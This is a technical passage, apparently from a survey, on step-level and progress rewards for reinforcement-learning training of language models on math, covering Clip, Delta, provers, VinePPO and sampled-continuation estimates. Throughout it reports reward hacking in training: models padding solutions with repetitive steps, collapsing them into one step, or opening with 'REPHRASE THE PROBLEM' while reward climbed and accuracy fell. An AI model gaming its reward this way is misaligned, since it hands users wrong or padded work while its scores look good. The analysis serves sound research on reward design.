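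Another of Rahman and colleagues' designs also divided by the number of steps in the solution, but it led to too few steps instead of too many. Each step received +1 or −1 divided by that number, and the model learned to write its entire solution as a single step. This happened because the method subtracts the average step reward across the group from each step's reward before adding them up. When most steps are correct, this average is positive, so a solution with ten correct steps has it subtracted ten times, while a solution with one step has it subtracted once.

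Adding a reward for correct answers does not fix the problem with averaging step scores either. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) combined averaged PRM scores with the outcome reward in GRPO. The model filled its solutions with verbose, repetitive steps, so they grew without limit, and accuracy ended below that of GRPO without step scores.

An average has an upper limit, but that limit is no protection when the scorer gives long answers higher scores. *PAPO* (2026) trained a model only on a score for the quality of the whole response, with a maximum of 1. Accuracy rose normally to 44.0% over the first 300 updates. Then responses became much longer, because verbose ones scored higher. After update 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 updates, while the reward reached its maximum.

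Gao and colleagues also tried standard normalisation, which rescales the scores relative to those of other samples. It only delayed the collapse. Accuracy was 29.66% after two passes through the data and 12.36% after five.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two rules that stop the total from growing with the number of steps. The first, *Clip*, subtracts a threshold η from each score and then replaces any positive result with zero:

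$$r_k=\min(c_k-\eta,\;0)$$

Under Clip, a step that scores above the threshold gets no reward, so repeating it doesn't raise the return. A step that scores below the threshold gets a negative reward each time it appears. On the hand-padded solutions, the return under Clip fell as the padding grew.

The penalties depend heavily on the threshold. In the counting problem, a threshold of 0.50 penalises only the miscount, by 0.20. The restatement of the range is not penalised, and ten more restatements would not be either. A threshold of 0.90 penalises each restatement by 0.40, but it also penalises the good plan that opened the solution by 0.40. The model would then get more reward by skipping the plan, if it could, and writing as few steps as possible until its score was high.

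The second rule, *Delta*, uses the change in score between neighbouring steps. It drops the score of the last step, since the success reward already covers the final answer:

$$r_k=\begin{cases}c_k-c_{k+1} & \text{if } k<K-1\\ c_k & \text{if } k=K-1\\ 0 & \text{if } k=K\end{cases}$$

To find what a step is worth in training, add up the rewards from that step to the end. For any step k before the last,

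$$\sum_{j=k}^{K}r_j=(c_k-c_{k+1})+(c_{k+1}-c_{k+2})+\dots+(c_{K-2}-c_{K-1})+c_{K-1}=c_k.$$

The later scores cancel, so only the score of step k remains. With the success reward included, the return-to-go is c<sub>k</sub> + 5R for every step except the last, where it is 5R. For the whole solution it is c<sub>1</sub> + 5R, which cannot exceed 6 however many steps the model writes. The solution that received 146.42 would have received about 1. With these weights, padding cannot give an incorrect solution a higher total than a correct one, because a correct solution always gets at least 5 and an incorrect one at most 1.

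### The unusual sign of Delta

Delta resembles potential-based shaping, since both use differences between neighbouring scores as rewards and both telescope, but its sign is reversed. In potential-based shaping, the reward is the score after a step minus the score before it, so an improvement earns a positive reward. *TACO* (2026), a method for models that call tools, has the same sign. It checks whether the model would answer correctly before and after it uses a tool, and the reward is the later result minus the earlier one. Delta's reward is the present score minus the *next* one, so a step earns a positive reward if the step after it has a lower score.

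The table shows this calculation for the counting problem. It uses the success probabilities as scores and a success reward of 1 instead of 5 to keep the numbers simple. The success reward is included in the return-to-go columns but not in the reward columns.

| Step | Score | Raw scores: return-to-go | Delta: reward | Delta: return-to-go | Potential-based: reward | Potential-based: return-to-go |
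|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Makes the plan | 0.50 | 4.20 | 0 | 1.50 | +0.30 | 0.80 |
| 2. Restates the range | 0.50 | 3.70 | +0.20 | 1.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3. Miscounts | 0.30 | 3.20 | −0.60 | 1.30 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| 4. Corrects the count | 0.90 | 2.90 | +0.90 | 1.90 | +0.60 | 0.70 |
| 5. Answers 47 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.10 |

The Delta rewards make little sense individually and are meaningful only when summed. The restatement gets +0.20 because a mistake follows it, and the miscount gets −0.60 because the model then corrects it. Among the first four steps, the correction has the highest return-to-go and the miscount the lowest. With raw scores, the return-to-go depends mostly on how many steps remain, so the plan has the highest return-to-go and the miscount has a higher one than its correction.

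Summing the step rewards cancels the intermediate scores, and the sign of the difference determines which score remains. In potential-based shaping, the score before the step remains, with a minus sign, and acts only as a baseline. Delta instead leaves the score after the step, with a plus sign. Because that score depends on which step the model chose, it changes the average update, and the 1999 theorem does not cover it. Forbes and colleagues later found, using step labels of −1 and 1, that Delta can change which solution earns the most reward.

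Delta also has to depart from the theorem to teach the model anything that the success reward would not. What it adds is clearer after PPO subtracts its value network's prediction. Suppose that the prediction is exact and the scores are the model's true success probabilities. Before any step except the last, the prediction is then twice the current success probability, once for the coming score and once for the outcome. The plan's weight is 1.50 − 0.40 = 1.10, compared with 0.80 under potential-based shaping, and the difference of +0.30 is exactly the plan's progress. For the next three steps, the differences are 0, −0.20 and +0.60, which also equal their progress. In this ideal case, Delta amounts to the ordinary success reward plus a reward for each step's own progress, despite its reversed sign.

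Gao and colleagues' scores were far from this ideal because they reflected the success rate of the larger model that wrote the continuations, and they counted a step as correct if at least one of eight continuations succeeded. If that model had the success probabilities in the table, the miscount would score 0.94 and the correction almost 1. The correction would earn about +0.06 for its progress instead of +0.60.

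Delta limits the total return, but it can still favour extra steps. Policy-gradient methods leave earlier rewards out of a step's return-to-go because a step normally cannot affect them. Under Delta it can, because the score of step k is subtracted from the reward for step k − 1. The return-to-go used to adjust step k therefore includes the score but not the deduction. Suppose the model is ready to give a correct answer. With Gao and colleagues' weights, answering now has a return-to-go of 5, while restating something first and then answering has a return-to-go of up to 6 at the moment of that choice. Each update therefore slightly favours an extra step, even though that step doesn't raise the solution's total return.

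Gao and colleagues remove this bias by combining the two rules. They clip the scores first and then apply Delta to the clipped values. Since a clipped score is never positive, an extra step can do no better than finishing.

### How much the remedies helped

The table shows accuracy on MATH for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. "Sampled" means that the model chose its tokens at random according to their probabilities.

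| Reward | Greedy (%) | Sampled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Success reward alone | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| With raw PRM scores, after one pass | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| With Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| With Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Both rules prevented the collapse. After five passes through the data, models trained with either rule were about 19 points better than the model trained on raw scores was after one pass. Because the PRM was the same, a gap this large leaves little doubt that the form of the reward mattered.

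It is much less certain that step rewards improved on the success reward. With greedy decoding, Clip alone was slightly worse than the success reward, and Delta alone was better by 0.10 points, or five of the 5,000 test problems. The two together gained 0.86 points, or 43 problems. The study's table has no error bars. If we treat the results for the combination and the success reward as independent samples, the standard error of their difference is about 0.9 points, as large as the gain. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that because both models were tested on the same problems, but retraining either model with a different random seed would add variation.

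Results on other models give the combined rule a little more support. Gao and colleagues trained six Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, each with and without the clipped and differenced scores. On MATH, adding the scores improved greedy accuracy for five of the six models, by 0.22 to 0.86 points, and reduced it by 0.42 points for the other. Sampled accuracy improved for all six, by about 1.2 points on average, which is unlikely to be due to chance, although the models are closely related.

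When the models got 16 attempts at each problem and needed only one correct answer, the average gain fell to about 0.1 points, with no change for one model and a small loss for another. Gao and colleagues treat this measure as a rough upper limit on what a model can do. If they are right, the step rewards made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve sometimes, but did little to help them solve new ones.

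Step rewards contributed little to some of the study's most striking improvements. Sampled accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct rose from 52.76% to 81.22%, but the success reward alone raised it to 79.95%. The starting figure was low because the untrained model tended to produce strange characters during sampling.

Ordinary changes to the training setup raised accuracy more than the step scores did. With the success reward alone, sampling eight solutions per question in each batch instead of one raised the small model's greedy accuracy by 1.46 points, from 29.12% to 30.58%. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, using four times as many questions per batch added 1.08 points, compared with 0.40 from adding the clipped and differenced scores.

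## Whose chance of success should progress measure?

A success probability is always defined for a particular policy, and a step that helps one model may do nothing for another. Gao and colleagues took theirs from a larger model without asking whether it was the right one to use. *Rewarding Progress*, released in October 2024 and published at ICLR 2025, focuses on this choice. Setlur and colleagues measure progress under a second model, which they call the *prover*, and argue that the best prover is often not the strongest model available.

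### The effective reward

Let π be the policy in training and μ the prover. Q<sup>π</sup>(s,a) is the probability that π reaches a correct answer after adding step a to prefix s, and Q<sup>μ</sup>(s,a) is the same probability for the prover. V<sup>μ</sup>(s) is the prover's success probability before the step. The model writes the step, and the prover's advantage is the resulting change in the prover's own prospects:

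$$A^\mu(s,a)=Q^\mu(s,a)-V^\mu(s)$$

Training weights each step by what Setlur and colleagues call the *effective reward*,

$$Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,A^\mu(s_t,a_t),$$

where α sets how much the prover counts. The first term keeps the model working towards its own correct answers. With the second term alone, training would resemble imitation learning, where a model learns to match another policy or improve on it slightly.

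Nobody knows these probabilities exactly. In training, the outcome of the sampled solution, 1 or 0, replaces Q<sup>π</sup>. To estimate the prover's advantage, Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned Google's open model Gemma 9B to predict the prover's success probability from a prefix. They call the resulting model a *process advantage verifier* (PAV). The estimated advantage of a step is the PAV's prediction after the step minus its prediction before it.

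### Using the model as its own prover

The most obvious prover is the model itself. But Q<sup>π</sup> is the sum of V<sup>π</sup> and A<sup>π</sup>, so the effective reward becomes

$$Q^\pi(s,a)+\alpha A^\pi(s,a)=V^\pi(s)+(1+\alpha)A^\pi(s,a).$$

V<sup>π</sup>(s) is a baseline and has no effect on the average update, which leaves the ordinary advantage multiplied by 1 + α. The update therefore has the same direction as the one that the outcome reward gives and is 1 + α times as long, although Setlur and colleagues say that the two are exactly the same. In the earlier calculation with two kinds of opening, α = 3 raises the average push towards the good plan from 0.12 to 0.48.

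The extra reward can still reduce the noise in the updates. With α = 5 in the same calculation, the average push is 0.72 and its variance is 0.122. The variance relative to the square of the push is about an eleventh of what we get from the outcome minus a good baseline, so training would need about an eleventh as many samples for the same precision. Kazemnejad and colleagues' VinePPO relies on this kind of benefit. Setlur and colleagues describe it as the special case where the prover and the policy are the same, and they expect much smaller gains from it than from a well-chosen prover.

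They also point out that a model has advantages near zero on most steps if it almost never succeeds. Its own progress is then of little use for choosing between steps.

### Neither too weak nor too strong

A separate prover can have the same problem. Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with the equations 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49, whose solution is x = 1 and y = 7. One possible step eliminates y by doubling the first equation and subtracting the second. Another wrongly concludes that 10x + 9y = 25. A very weak prover fails after either step, while a very strong one succeeds after both because it detects the error and solves the equations its own way. Each therefore gives the two steps almost the same advantage. A moderately able prover continues from the step it is given, so it finds the right answer after the good step and x = 3, y = −1 after the bad one.

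To vary a prover's strength, they use *best-of-K* policies. Such a policy samples K complete solutions from the model and returns the one that an outcome model scores highest. If the scoring is perfect, it fails only when all K solutions are wrong, so

$$Q^{\text{best-of-}K}(s,a)=1-\big(1-Q^\pi(s,a)\big)^K.$$

Suppose one step leaves the model with a success probability of 0.10 and another leaves it with 0.30.

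| K | After the worse step | After the better step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Four attempts double the gap between the steps, and 32 attempts almost remove it. The best K depends on the difficulty of the problem. For steps with success probabilities of 0.01 and 0.03, the gap grows from 0.02 to 0.08 at K = 4 and to 0.35 at K = 32. For steps at 0.70 and 0.90, it shrinks from 0.20 to less than 0.01 at K = 4. A prover that separates steps well on hard problems can therefore barely separate them on easy ones, and may stop suiting a model as training progresses.

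Best-of-K provers rank the possible next steps in the same order as the model's own success probabilities, because their chance of success always rises with Q<sup>π</sup>. Only the sizes of the differences between steps change. A prover that is a different model can reverse the ranking.

### The theorem on complementary provers

Setlur and colleagues call a prover *complementary* if it separates the model's possible steps clearly without disagreeing too much about which are better. Their main theorem, for α = 1, gives a lower bound on the improvement from one update:

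$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[V^{\pi'}(s)-V^{\pi}(s)\big]\;\ge\;\beta\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^\mu(s,a)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^\mu(s,a)A^\pi(s,a)\big]\Big]$$

Here π′ is the policy after the update, ρ is a distribution over prefixes, η is the learning rate and β is a positive constant. The variance measures how well the prover separates the steps. The second term measures alignment and is negative when steps that raise the prover's chance of success tend to lower the model's own, so misalignment reduces the bound.

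The theorem makes idealised assumptions. The policy has a separate adjustable number for every possible step after every prefix, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. The update is a *natural policy gradient* with a very small learning rate, which here multiplies each step's probability by an exponential of its effective reward and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The trainer knows the exact Q<sup>π</sup> and A<sup>μ</sup> of every step, including steps the model didn't sample.

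Setlur and colleagues conclude from this bound that a prover weaker than the model can still improve it. A weak prover's chance of success may vary more from step to step than the model's does, even if its overall success rate is low. For best-of-K provers, they conclude that when the model's success probabilities are around 1/K or lower, the variance term grows by a factor of about K<sup>2</sup>, while alignment worsens by at most a factor of about K.

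However, the printed proof does not establish the bound. At one point the argument gives the prover's average advantage under the old policy minus its average under the new one, and the next line has this difference the wrong way round. We can calculate the effect directly for a single decision, with later behaviour held fixed. The update changes each step's log-probability by η(A<sup>π</sup> + αA<sup>μ</sup>), apart from a constant, so to first order the model's success probability changes by

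$$\eta\Big(\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^\pi\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^\pi A^\mu\big]\Big).$$

This expression does not include the variance of the prover's advantages. Suppose two steps are equally likely. The first has an advantage of +0.05 for the model and −0.10 for the prover, and the second has an advantage of −0.05 for the model and +0.10 for the prover. With α = 1, the two terms in the theorem are 0.01 and −0.005, which sum to 0.005. But the bracket in the direct calculation is 0.0025 − 0.005 = −0.0025, so the update makes the model worse at this decision.

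After this correction, the advice to choose a complementary prover mostly holds, but the claim that variance helps by itself does not. The alignment term is largest when the prover separates the steps clearly and ranks them in the same order as the model's own success probabilities. If the two steps in the best-of-K table are equally likely, moving from K = 1 to K = 4 doubles the term, and K = 32 cuts it to about a sixth.

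The calculation also covers only one update. If the model currently fails after every step, its own advantages are all zero, and the prover can't raise the model's success rate immediately. But the prover might still steer the model to prefixes from which it can learn to succeed later.

### Tests on a toy task and in search

Setlur and colleagues first tested the idea on a task where they could calculate the probabilities almost exactly. A small network had to write ten tokens, from a vocabulary of 15, that contained a hidden sequence such as 3, 6, 0, 3, 5. Its reward was 1 if the sequence appeared and 0 otherwise. The prover was a simple rule that favoured the next correct token whenever the latest tokens matched the start of the hidden sequence. A strength parameter set how much it favoured that token.

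The network began by imitating a rule of strength 5. With a prover of strength 10, it reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 1,000 updates, while training on the outcome alone took more than 10,000. Only provers with strengths between about 8 and 15 helped. Outside that range, the advantages were close to zero on most prefixes, as expected from the argument about weak and strong provers.

They then used the effective reward to guide *beam search*, which changes how a model searches for an answer without training it further. The search samples three next steps from each of a fixed number of partial solutions, then keeps the same number of highest-scoring results. They fine-tuned Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH and used a best-of-4 prover for each. The comparison method sampled complete solutions and used an outcome model to select one.

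Beam search with the effective reward was 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate. In the paper's graphs, it matches the comparison method's accuracy at 128 samples with a fifth of the compute for the 2B model, half for the 9B model and two thirds for the 27B model. The accompanying text gives larger reductions in compute, of five to ten times.

The choice of prover mattered here too. For the 2B model, best-of-4 was a better prover than either best-of-2 or best-of-32. Among the three models tried as provers, the 9B model worked best for the 2B model, and the 27B model worked best for the 9B model. But for the 27B model, the 9B prover did better than the 27B prover.

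Some of the gain in search may come from correcting errors in the scorers rather than from exploring different solutions. Setlur and colleagues found that, at every step they examined, the effective reward predicted a solution's final outcome better than their estimate of Q<sup>π</sup> did. It could not have outperformed an exact estimate, because the true Q<sup>π</sup> is the probability of success. Adding the prover's advantage must therefore have compensated for errors in the estimate.

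### Results in reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, Setlur and colleagues started from 2B and 9B models that they had fine-tuned further on correct solutions. They used REINFORCE with a learned baseline and a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. They chose α = 5 for the smaller model and α = 3 for the larger by testing on held-out problems.

The effective reward raised accuracy by 11 points for the 2B model and 15 points for the 9B model. The reported gain over training on the outcome alone was more than 7 points for both models. The 2B model also matched the accuracy of outcome training in about a sixth as many updates. The training curves in the appendix show somewhat smaller advantages for the 9B model, which gained 6 points over outcome training and matched its accuracy in a fifth as many updates.

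Three training runs with the effective reward gave accuracies of 25.73% to 25.85% for the 2B model and 55.61% to 55.89% for the 9B model, so the random seed made little difference. The test had 500 problems, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points. A gain of 7 points is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

The models also kept their advantage over outcome training when they had many attempts at a problem. For the 2B model, it remained above 7 points at every number of attempts up to 128. With 64 or more attempts, the outcome-trained model did worse than the original fine-tuned model, perhaps because its solutions had become too similar. Setlur and colleagues also combined beam search with the trained policy. On problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts, this combination, with only 16 or 32 attempts, solved substantially more than outcome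 training did. These results differ from those of Gao and colleagues, whose step rewards barely raised accuracy over 16 attempts.

Setlur and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration. The effective reward can encourage a good opening even when the solution fails, so the model keeps trying openings that have not yet led it to a correct answer.

They tried the original fine-tuned 2B and 9B models as provers, and the 2B prover was better for both policies. Each prover became weaker than the policy within a few updates, yet a scorer trained once on its success rates continued to help. The success of a weak prover is their most surprising result, and the 9B policy is stronger evidence for it than the 2B policy. For the 2B policy, the prover was close to the policy's starting point, so its progress reward initially pointed in much the same direction as the outcome reward. Lower noise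 could explain much of the faster learning, as the calculation with α = 5 suggests. That explanation fits the 9B policy less well, because if lower noise were the whole benefit, the 9B prover should have done at least as well as the 2B one.

Setlur and colleagues also tried discounting the strong prover's success according to how many steps it needed to finish, so that a helpful step would earn a reward for shortening the remaining work. But for the 2B policy, the discounted 9B prover still did worse than the ordinary 2B prover. They explain that the strong prover tends to ignore the existing text and write its own solution, so it needs about the same number of steps from any prefix.

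### "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM"

A strong prover caused more serious trouble when Setlur and colleagues rewarded its success probability instead of the change in that probability. With Q<sup>π</sup> + αQ<sup>μ</sup> as the reward, the model learned to begin every response with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", followed by a rushed paragraph in capital letters and an answer. Asked how many ways there are to choose a committee of 4 from 25 people, it wrote down the right formula but answered 104,005 instead of 12,650. Setlur and colleagues print four of the model's answers, and only one is correct.

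Suppose the prover has a 95% chance of success both before and after the model writes that opening line. With α = 3, a reward based on the prover's success probability gives the line 3 × 0.95 = 2.85, almost three times the reward for a correct final answer. A reward for progress gives the line nothing, because the prover's advantage is 0.95 − 0.95 = 0. The model could have earned more by writing the opening and then answering correctly, but it did not learn to do so. Setlur and colleagues saw similar behaviour in several training runs.

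The failure is puzzling because the two rewards differ only by αV<sup>μ</sup>(s), a baseline, and so should have the same effect on average. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the failure to noise, since training adjusts only the steps that the model happens to sample. If the model samples the empty opening, the large positive reward makes that opening more likely, even though other openings would have earned about as much. The model then samples it more often, and training reinforces it again. But their trainer subtracted a learned baseline, which should have removed most of this shared reward, so the explanation works only if that baseline was inaccurate or slow to adapt.

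They saw a similar collapse when they rewarded steps with the starting model's success probability, which earlier automatically trained process reward models predict. Test accuracy fell quickly while the training reward kept rising. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that even without noise, using success probabilities as step rewards makes an inferior policy optimal in some tasks.

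### Immediate credit and summed credit

Setlur and colleagues argue in an appendix to *Rewarding Progress* that the prover's advantage is a potential-based shaping reward, with αV<sup>μ</sup> as the potential. They conclude that a policy optimal for the effective reward is also optimal for the outcome reward. The advantage is a difference in potential, but the theorem on potential-based shaping also requires training to count the differences at later steps, and their method leaves those out.

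If we add up the prover's advantages from step t to the end of the solution, the sum telescopes to R − V<sup>μ</sup>(s<sub>t</sub>), so the total weight is

$$R+\alpha\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}A^\mu(s_k,a_k)=(1+\alpha)R-\alpha V^\mu(s_t).$$

This is the outcome multiplied by a constant, minus a baseline. *Any* prover, even a bad one, would then give the same average direction as the outcome reward. Jia and colleagues prove the matching result for optimal policies. If the reward is any policy's advantage, summed over the whole solution, the best policy is the same as under the outcome reward. They add that a small error in the estimated advantages reduces accuracy by only a limited amount, provided the data cover the steps that matter.

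The effective reward instead combines Q<sup>π</sup>, which covers everything up to the final answer, with A<sup>μ</sup>, which covers only the current step. Setlur and colleagues get this form by holding the distribution of prefixes fixed at the previous policy's, so the gradient ignores how a step affects later progress. Their learned baseline has the same form because it predicts only the average of Q<sup>π</sup> + αA<sup>μ</sup> at the current prefix.

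Suppose a model can open the counting problem in two ways. It can plan to add the counts of multiples of 3 and 5 and subtract the overlap, or it can start listing the numbers one by one. The model succeeds 50% of the time after the plan and 40% of the time after starting a list. The prover is a weaker model that often forgets to subtract the overlap. It succeeds 25% of the time before the first step, 20% after the plan and 40% after the start of a list. With α = 3, the average weights are as follows.

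| | Plan | List |
|---|---|---|
| Model's success probability | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Prover's success probability | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Prover's advantage for this step | −0.05 | +0.15 |
| Prover's later advantages, on average | +0.30 | 0 |
| Weight with immediate credit | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Weight with summed credit | 1.25 | 0.85 |

With immediate credit, training favours the list, although the model is less likely to succeed with it. If the openings are equally likely at first, training lowers the model's accuracy from 45% towards 40%. Summed credit favours the plan instead, because the model completes the solution after the plan better than the prover would, and the later advantages add the missing 0.30.

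The prover can reverse the preference even if it favours the wrong opening only slightly. The true difference between the openings is 0.10, so with α = 3 the prover must favour the wrong opening by more than 0.10 / 3, or about 0.033. With α = 5, the margin must be more than 0.02.

Yet immediate credit also lets a prover push the model towards a good plan before the model can carry it out. By contrast, if the model currently fails after both openings, summed credit gives every solution a weight of −αV<sup>μ</sup>(s<sub>t</sub>). This weight is only a baseline, so the model learns nothing on average.

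The weight α sets how much progress counts alongside the outcome reward. If α were very large, training would favor whichever step most raises the *prover's* chance of success. By a standard result in reinforcement learning, a policy that always takes that step is at least as good as the prover, but it may be worse than the model was before training. This is a real risk when a 2B model is the prover for a 9B model.

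Setlur and colleagues searched for α by starting at 10 and halving it until training clearly beat the outcome reward, which happened at 5. They report that values between about 1.5 and 5.5 all did better than the outcome reward, so on MATH the prover's useful guidance outweighed its mistakes over a fairly wide range. This may not hold for a different task or prover, so a developer would need to check on held-out problems.

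### Other provers and their cost

Setlur and colleagues did not find an automatic way to choose a prover as the model improves. They suggest training the prover and model together, but leave this for future work. In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) keep the prover up to date more simply, by using the same underlying model but interrupting its reasoning and making it give its best answer at once.

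They divide long reasoning into *episodes*, which often begin where the model writes "Wait" or "Alternatively" and changes course. The progress reward for an episode is how much it changes the model's chance of answering correctly if the model must stop reasoning and answer immediately. Another round of checking that leaves this chance at 0.30 earns nothing, and an attempt that raises it from 0.30 to 0.50 earns 0.20. The interrupted model can't recover from a bad position by reasoning further, which probably keeps it from being too strong a prover.

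Qu and colleagues added this reward to the outcome reward for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Accuracy rose two to three times as much over the starting model as with outcome-only GRPO, and the models needed about two thirds as many tokens for the same performance. Their test differed from that of Setlur and colleagues because it also aimed to reduce the tokens used in long reasoning. *LLM-as-a-Verifier (2026)* takes its step-by-step rewards from a general-purpose language model instead of training a scorer. It reports faster learning than with sparse rewards in a robot task and for Qwen3-8B on MATH.

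Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* They measured progress by having the model continue from several points in each solution, so it was its own prover. After the same number of updates, Qwen2.5-1.5B was 1.5 points more accurate with this progress reward than with the outcome reward alone, which fits the theory that such a reward can only reduce noise. But the continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. With equal numbers of tokens, training on the outcome reward alone made 584 updates instead of 50 and finished 14.3 points ahead. With equal training time, it finished 7.8 points ahead.

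In a separate experiment with a different training setup, Singh and colleagues gave the progress reward a weight of 5. Accuracy ended 12.4 points lower than with outcome training, even though the update still closely matched the direction that should have improved accuracy. The model's choices became much more random, and it ended up very different from the starting model. They think the training optimised the reward too hard. Their weight is not directly comparable with the α of *Rewarding Progress*, because they also centred and rescaled the progress rewards within each solution.

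These experiments do not test a separate prover or a scorer trained in advance, and training such a scorer takes compute of its own. Setlur and colleagues estimate that training the 2B policy with their scorer took 2.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations, against 5.9 × 10<sup>18</sup> for outcome training to reach the same accuracy. That saving of 3.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> counts only the reinforcement learning. They also fine-tuned the 9B scorer for 20,000 updates on 32 prefixes each. If we assume 250 tokens per prefix and the usual six operations per parameter per token, this took about 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, more than twice the saving. Generating the training data took further compute, since they sampled 20 continuations for each prefix. The scorer would therefore have to serve several training runs before it saved compute overall.

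## How is progress estimated from sampled continuations?

A progress reward depends on the probability of success from each prefix, which can't be determined from the text alone. The most direct way to estimate it is to have a model finish the solution from that prefix several times and calculate the fraction of attempts that reach the right answer.

The trainer first cuts a solution into steps. From each prefix, starting with the bare problem, the model writes n continuations, and a program checks their final answers. If k of them are correct, the estimated success probability is k/n. The estimated progress of a step is the share after it minus the share before it:

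$$\hat A(s_t,a_t)=\frac{k_{t+1}}{n}-\frac{k_t}{n}$$

For the last step, the outcome itself replaces the later share. In the counting problem, suppose two of eight continuations succeed from the problem alone and five of eight succeed after the plan. The shares are 0.25 and 0.625, so the plan's estimated progress is +0.375, while its true progress is +0.30.

### How noisy the estimate is

If the true success probability is p, the share of n continuations that succeed has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With eight continuations and p = 0.5, that is about 0.18. Progress is the difference between two such shares, so its standard error is about 0.25. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps barely change the success probability, so this error is larger than the progress made by most steps.

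Restating the range, for example, makes no progress, so its reward should be zero. With eight continuations on each side, the estimated reward is exactly zero only about 20% of the time, and it is off by at least 0.25 about 45% of the time. Even the plan gets a zero or negative reward about 15% of the time. Cutting the standard error to 0.05 would take 200 continuations from every prefix.

The errors average out to zero over many solutions, and the estimate is less noisy than the reward it replaces, because a single outcome is a share with n = 1. In the earlier calculation with two kinds of opening, estimating progress from eight continuations per prefix gives the push on the parameter a variance of 0.012, compared with 0.038 for the outcome minus a good baseline and 0.002 for exact progress. Using only one continuation per prefix raises the variance to 0.077, above the 0.058 for the bare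 outcome.

### Fresh samples during training

VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al., 2024) samples new continuations from the current model at every step of every training solution. Their average rewards replace the estimates of PPO's value network, and all tokens in a step share its estimated advantage. The expected update is correct for any number of continuations, and sampling more of them only reduces the noise. A value network's systematic errors, by contrast, can bias the update.

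The obvious objection is that this method requires a lot of extra text. In the calculation above, estimating the progress of one opening takes 16 continuations. With about the same amount of text, the model could write 16 more complete solutions. Averaging over all 17 would reduce the variance of ordinary outcome training from 0.038 to about 0.002, which is lower than the 0.012 from sampled progress.

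Kazemnejad and colleagues nevertheless report that VinePPO reached the other methods' best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. Each round of training was usually slower, but it needed fewer rounds. One reason may be that the extra continuations only have to be generated, which modern software does quickly, and are not used in the more compute-intensive update. VinePPO also had higher test accuracy at the same training accuracy, which matters when hard problems with known answers are scarce. But in Singh and colleagues' experiment with a similar reward, outcome training performed much better given the same training time.

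### A scorer trained on sampled labels

A trainer can instead sample the continuations once, in advance, and train a model to predict their results. Scoring a new prefix then takes one pass through that model. *Math-Shepherd* took this approach in 2023. Its training set contained about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems and 270,000 to competition problems. The model LLemma-7B generated eight continuations from each step.

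*Math-Shepherd* described both kinds of label but trained its scorer on the coarser one, which marks a step as good if any continuation succeeds. It used this label for convenience, because a language model can learn a yes-or-no label by predicting one of two special tokens. The label is a poor measure of progress because it is as easy to get as Gao and colleagues' label and hides most gains, such as a rise in success rate from 0.50 to 0.90.

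In reinforcement learning, *Math-Shepherd* rewarded each step with its score rather than the change in score. Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when a learned outcome model supplied the reward. Gao and colleagues' model collapsed under a similar reward, but this one did not. A very low learning rate and a limit of 512 tokens may have limited how much it could pad its solutions.

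*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared the two kinds of label on 3 million examples, also with eight continuations per step. At first they did about equally well, probably because noise hid the difference. After the researchers filtered out unreliable examples, the yes-or-no labels were clearly better. However, the tests measured how well scorers picked good solutions and found errors. A share below 1 on a correct step is a defect for those purposes, but it is the information a trainer wants when measuring progress.

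The same work describes estimates from eight continuations as crude, but suggests that sampling more would probably not be worth the extra computation. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that labels made automatically can still be worse than those from people or a language model acting as judge. It adds that consensus filtering, which keeps only examples where different labelling methods agree, can make automatic labels more reliable.

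### Scorers that predict their own reliability

An ordinary scorer gives 0.5 both to a prefix it knows to be a coin toss and to one it cannot assess. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, trained a scorer that separates the two cases. For each prefix it predicts a mean μ, which serves as the usual score, and a concentration κ, which is higher when the scorer is more certain. Together they describe a range of plausible success probabilities q, and training makes the observed number of successes k as likely as possible under

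$$q\sim\mathrm{Beta}\big(\mu\kappa,\,(1-\mu)\kappa\big),\qquad k\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(n,q).$$

The standard deviation of q is √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)). At μ = 0.5, it is 0.22 for κ = 4 and 0.05 for κ = 99.

Li and colleagues argue that an ordinary scorer, trained to match the share k/n, learns the noise in its labels. This is a risk when data is scarce, but with plenty of data the noise averages out, because the usual training loss is lowest when the score equals the average share among prefixes the scorer cannot distinguish. Their real addition is κ, which describes how much the success probabilities of those prefixes differ.

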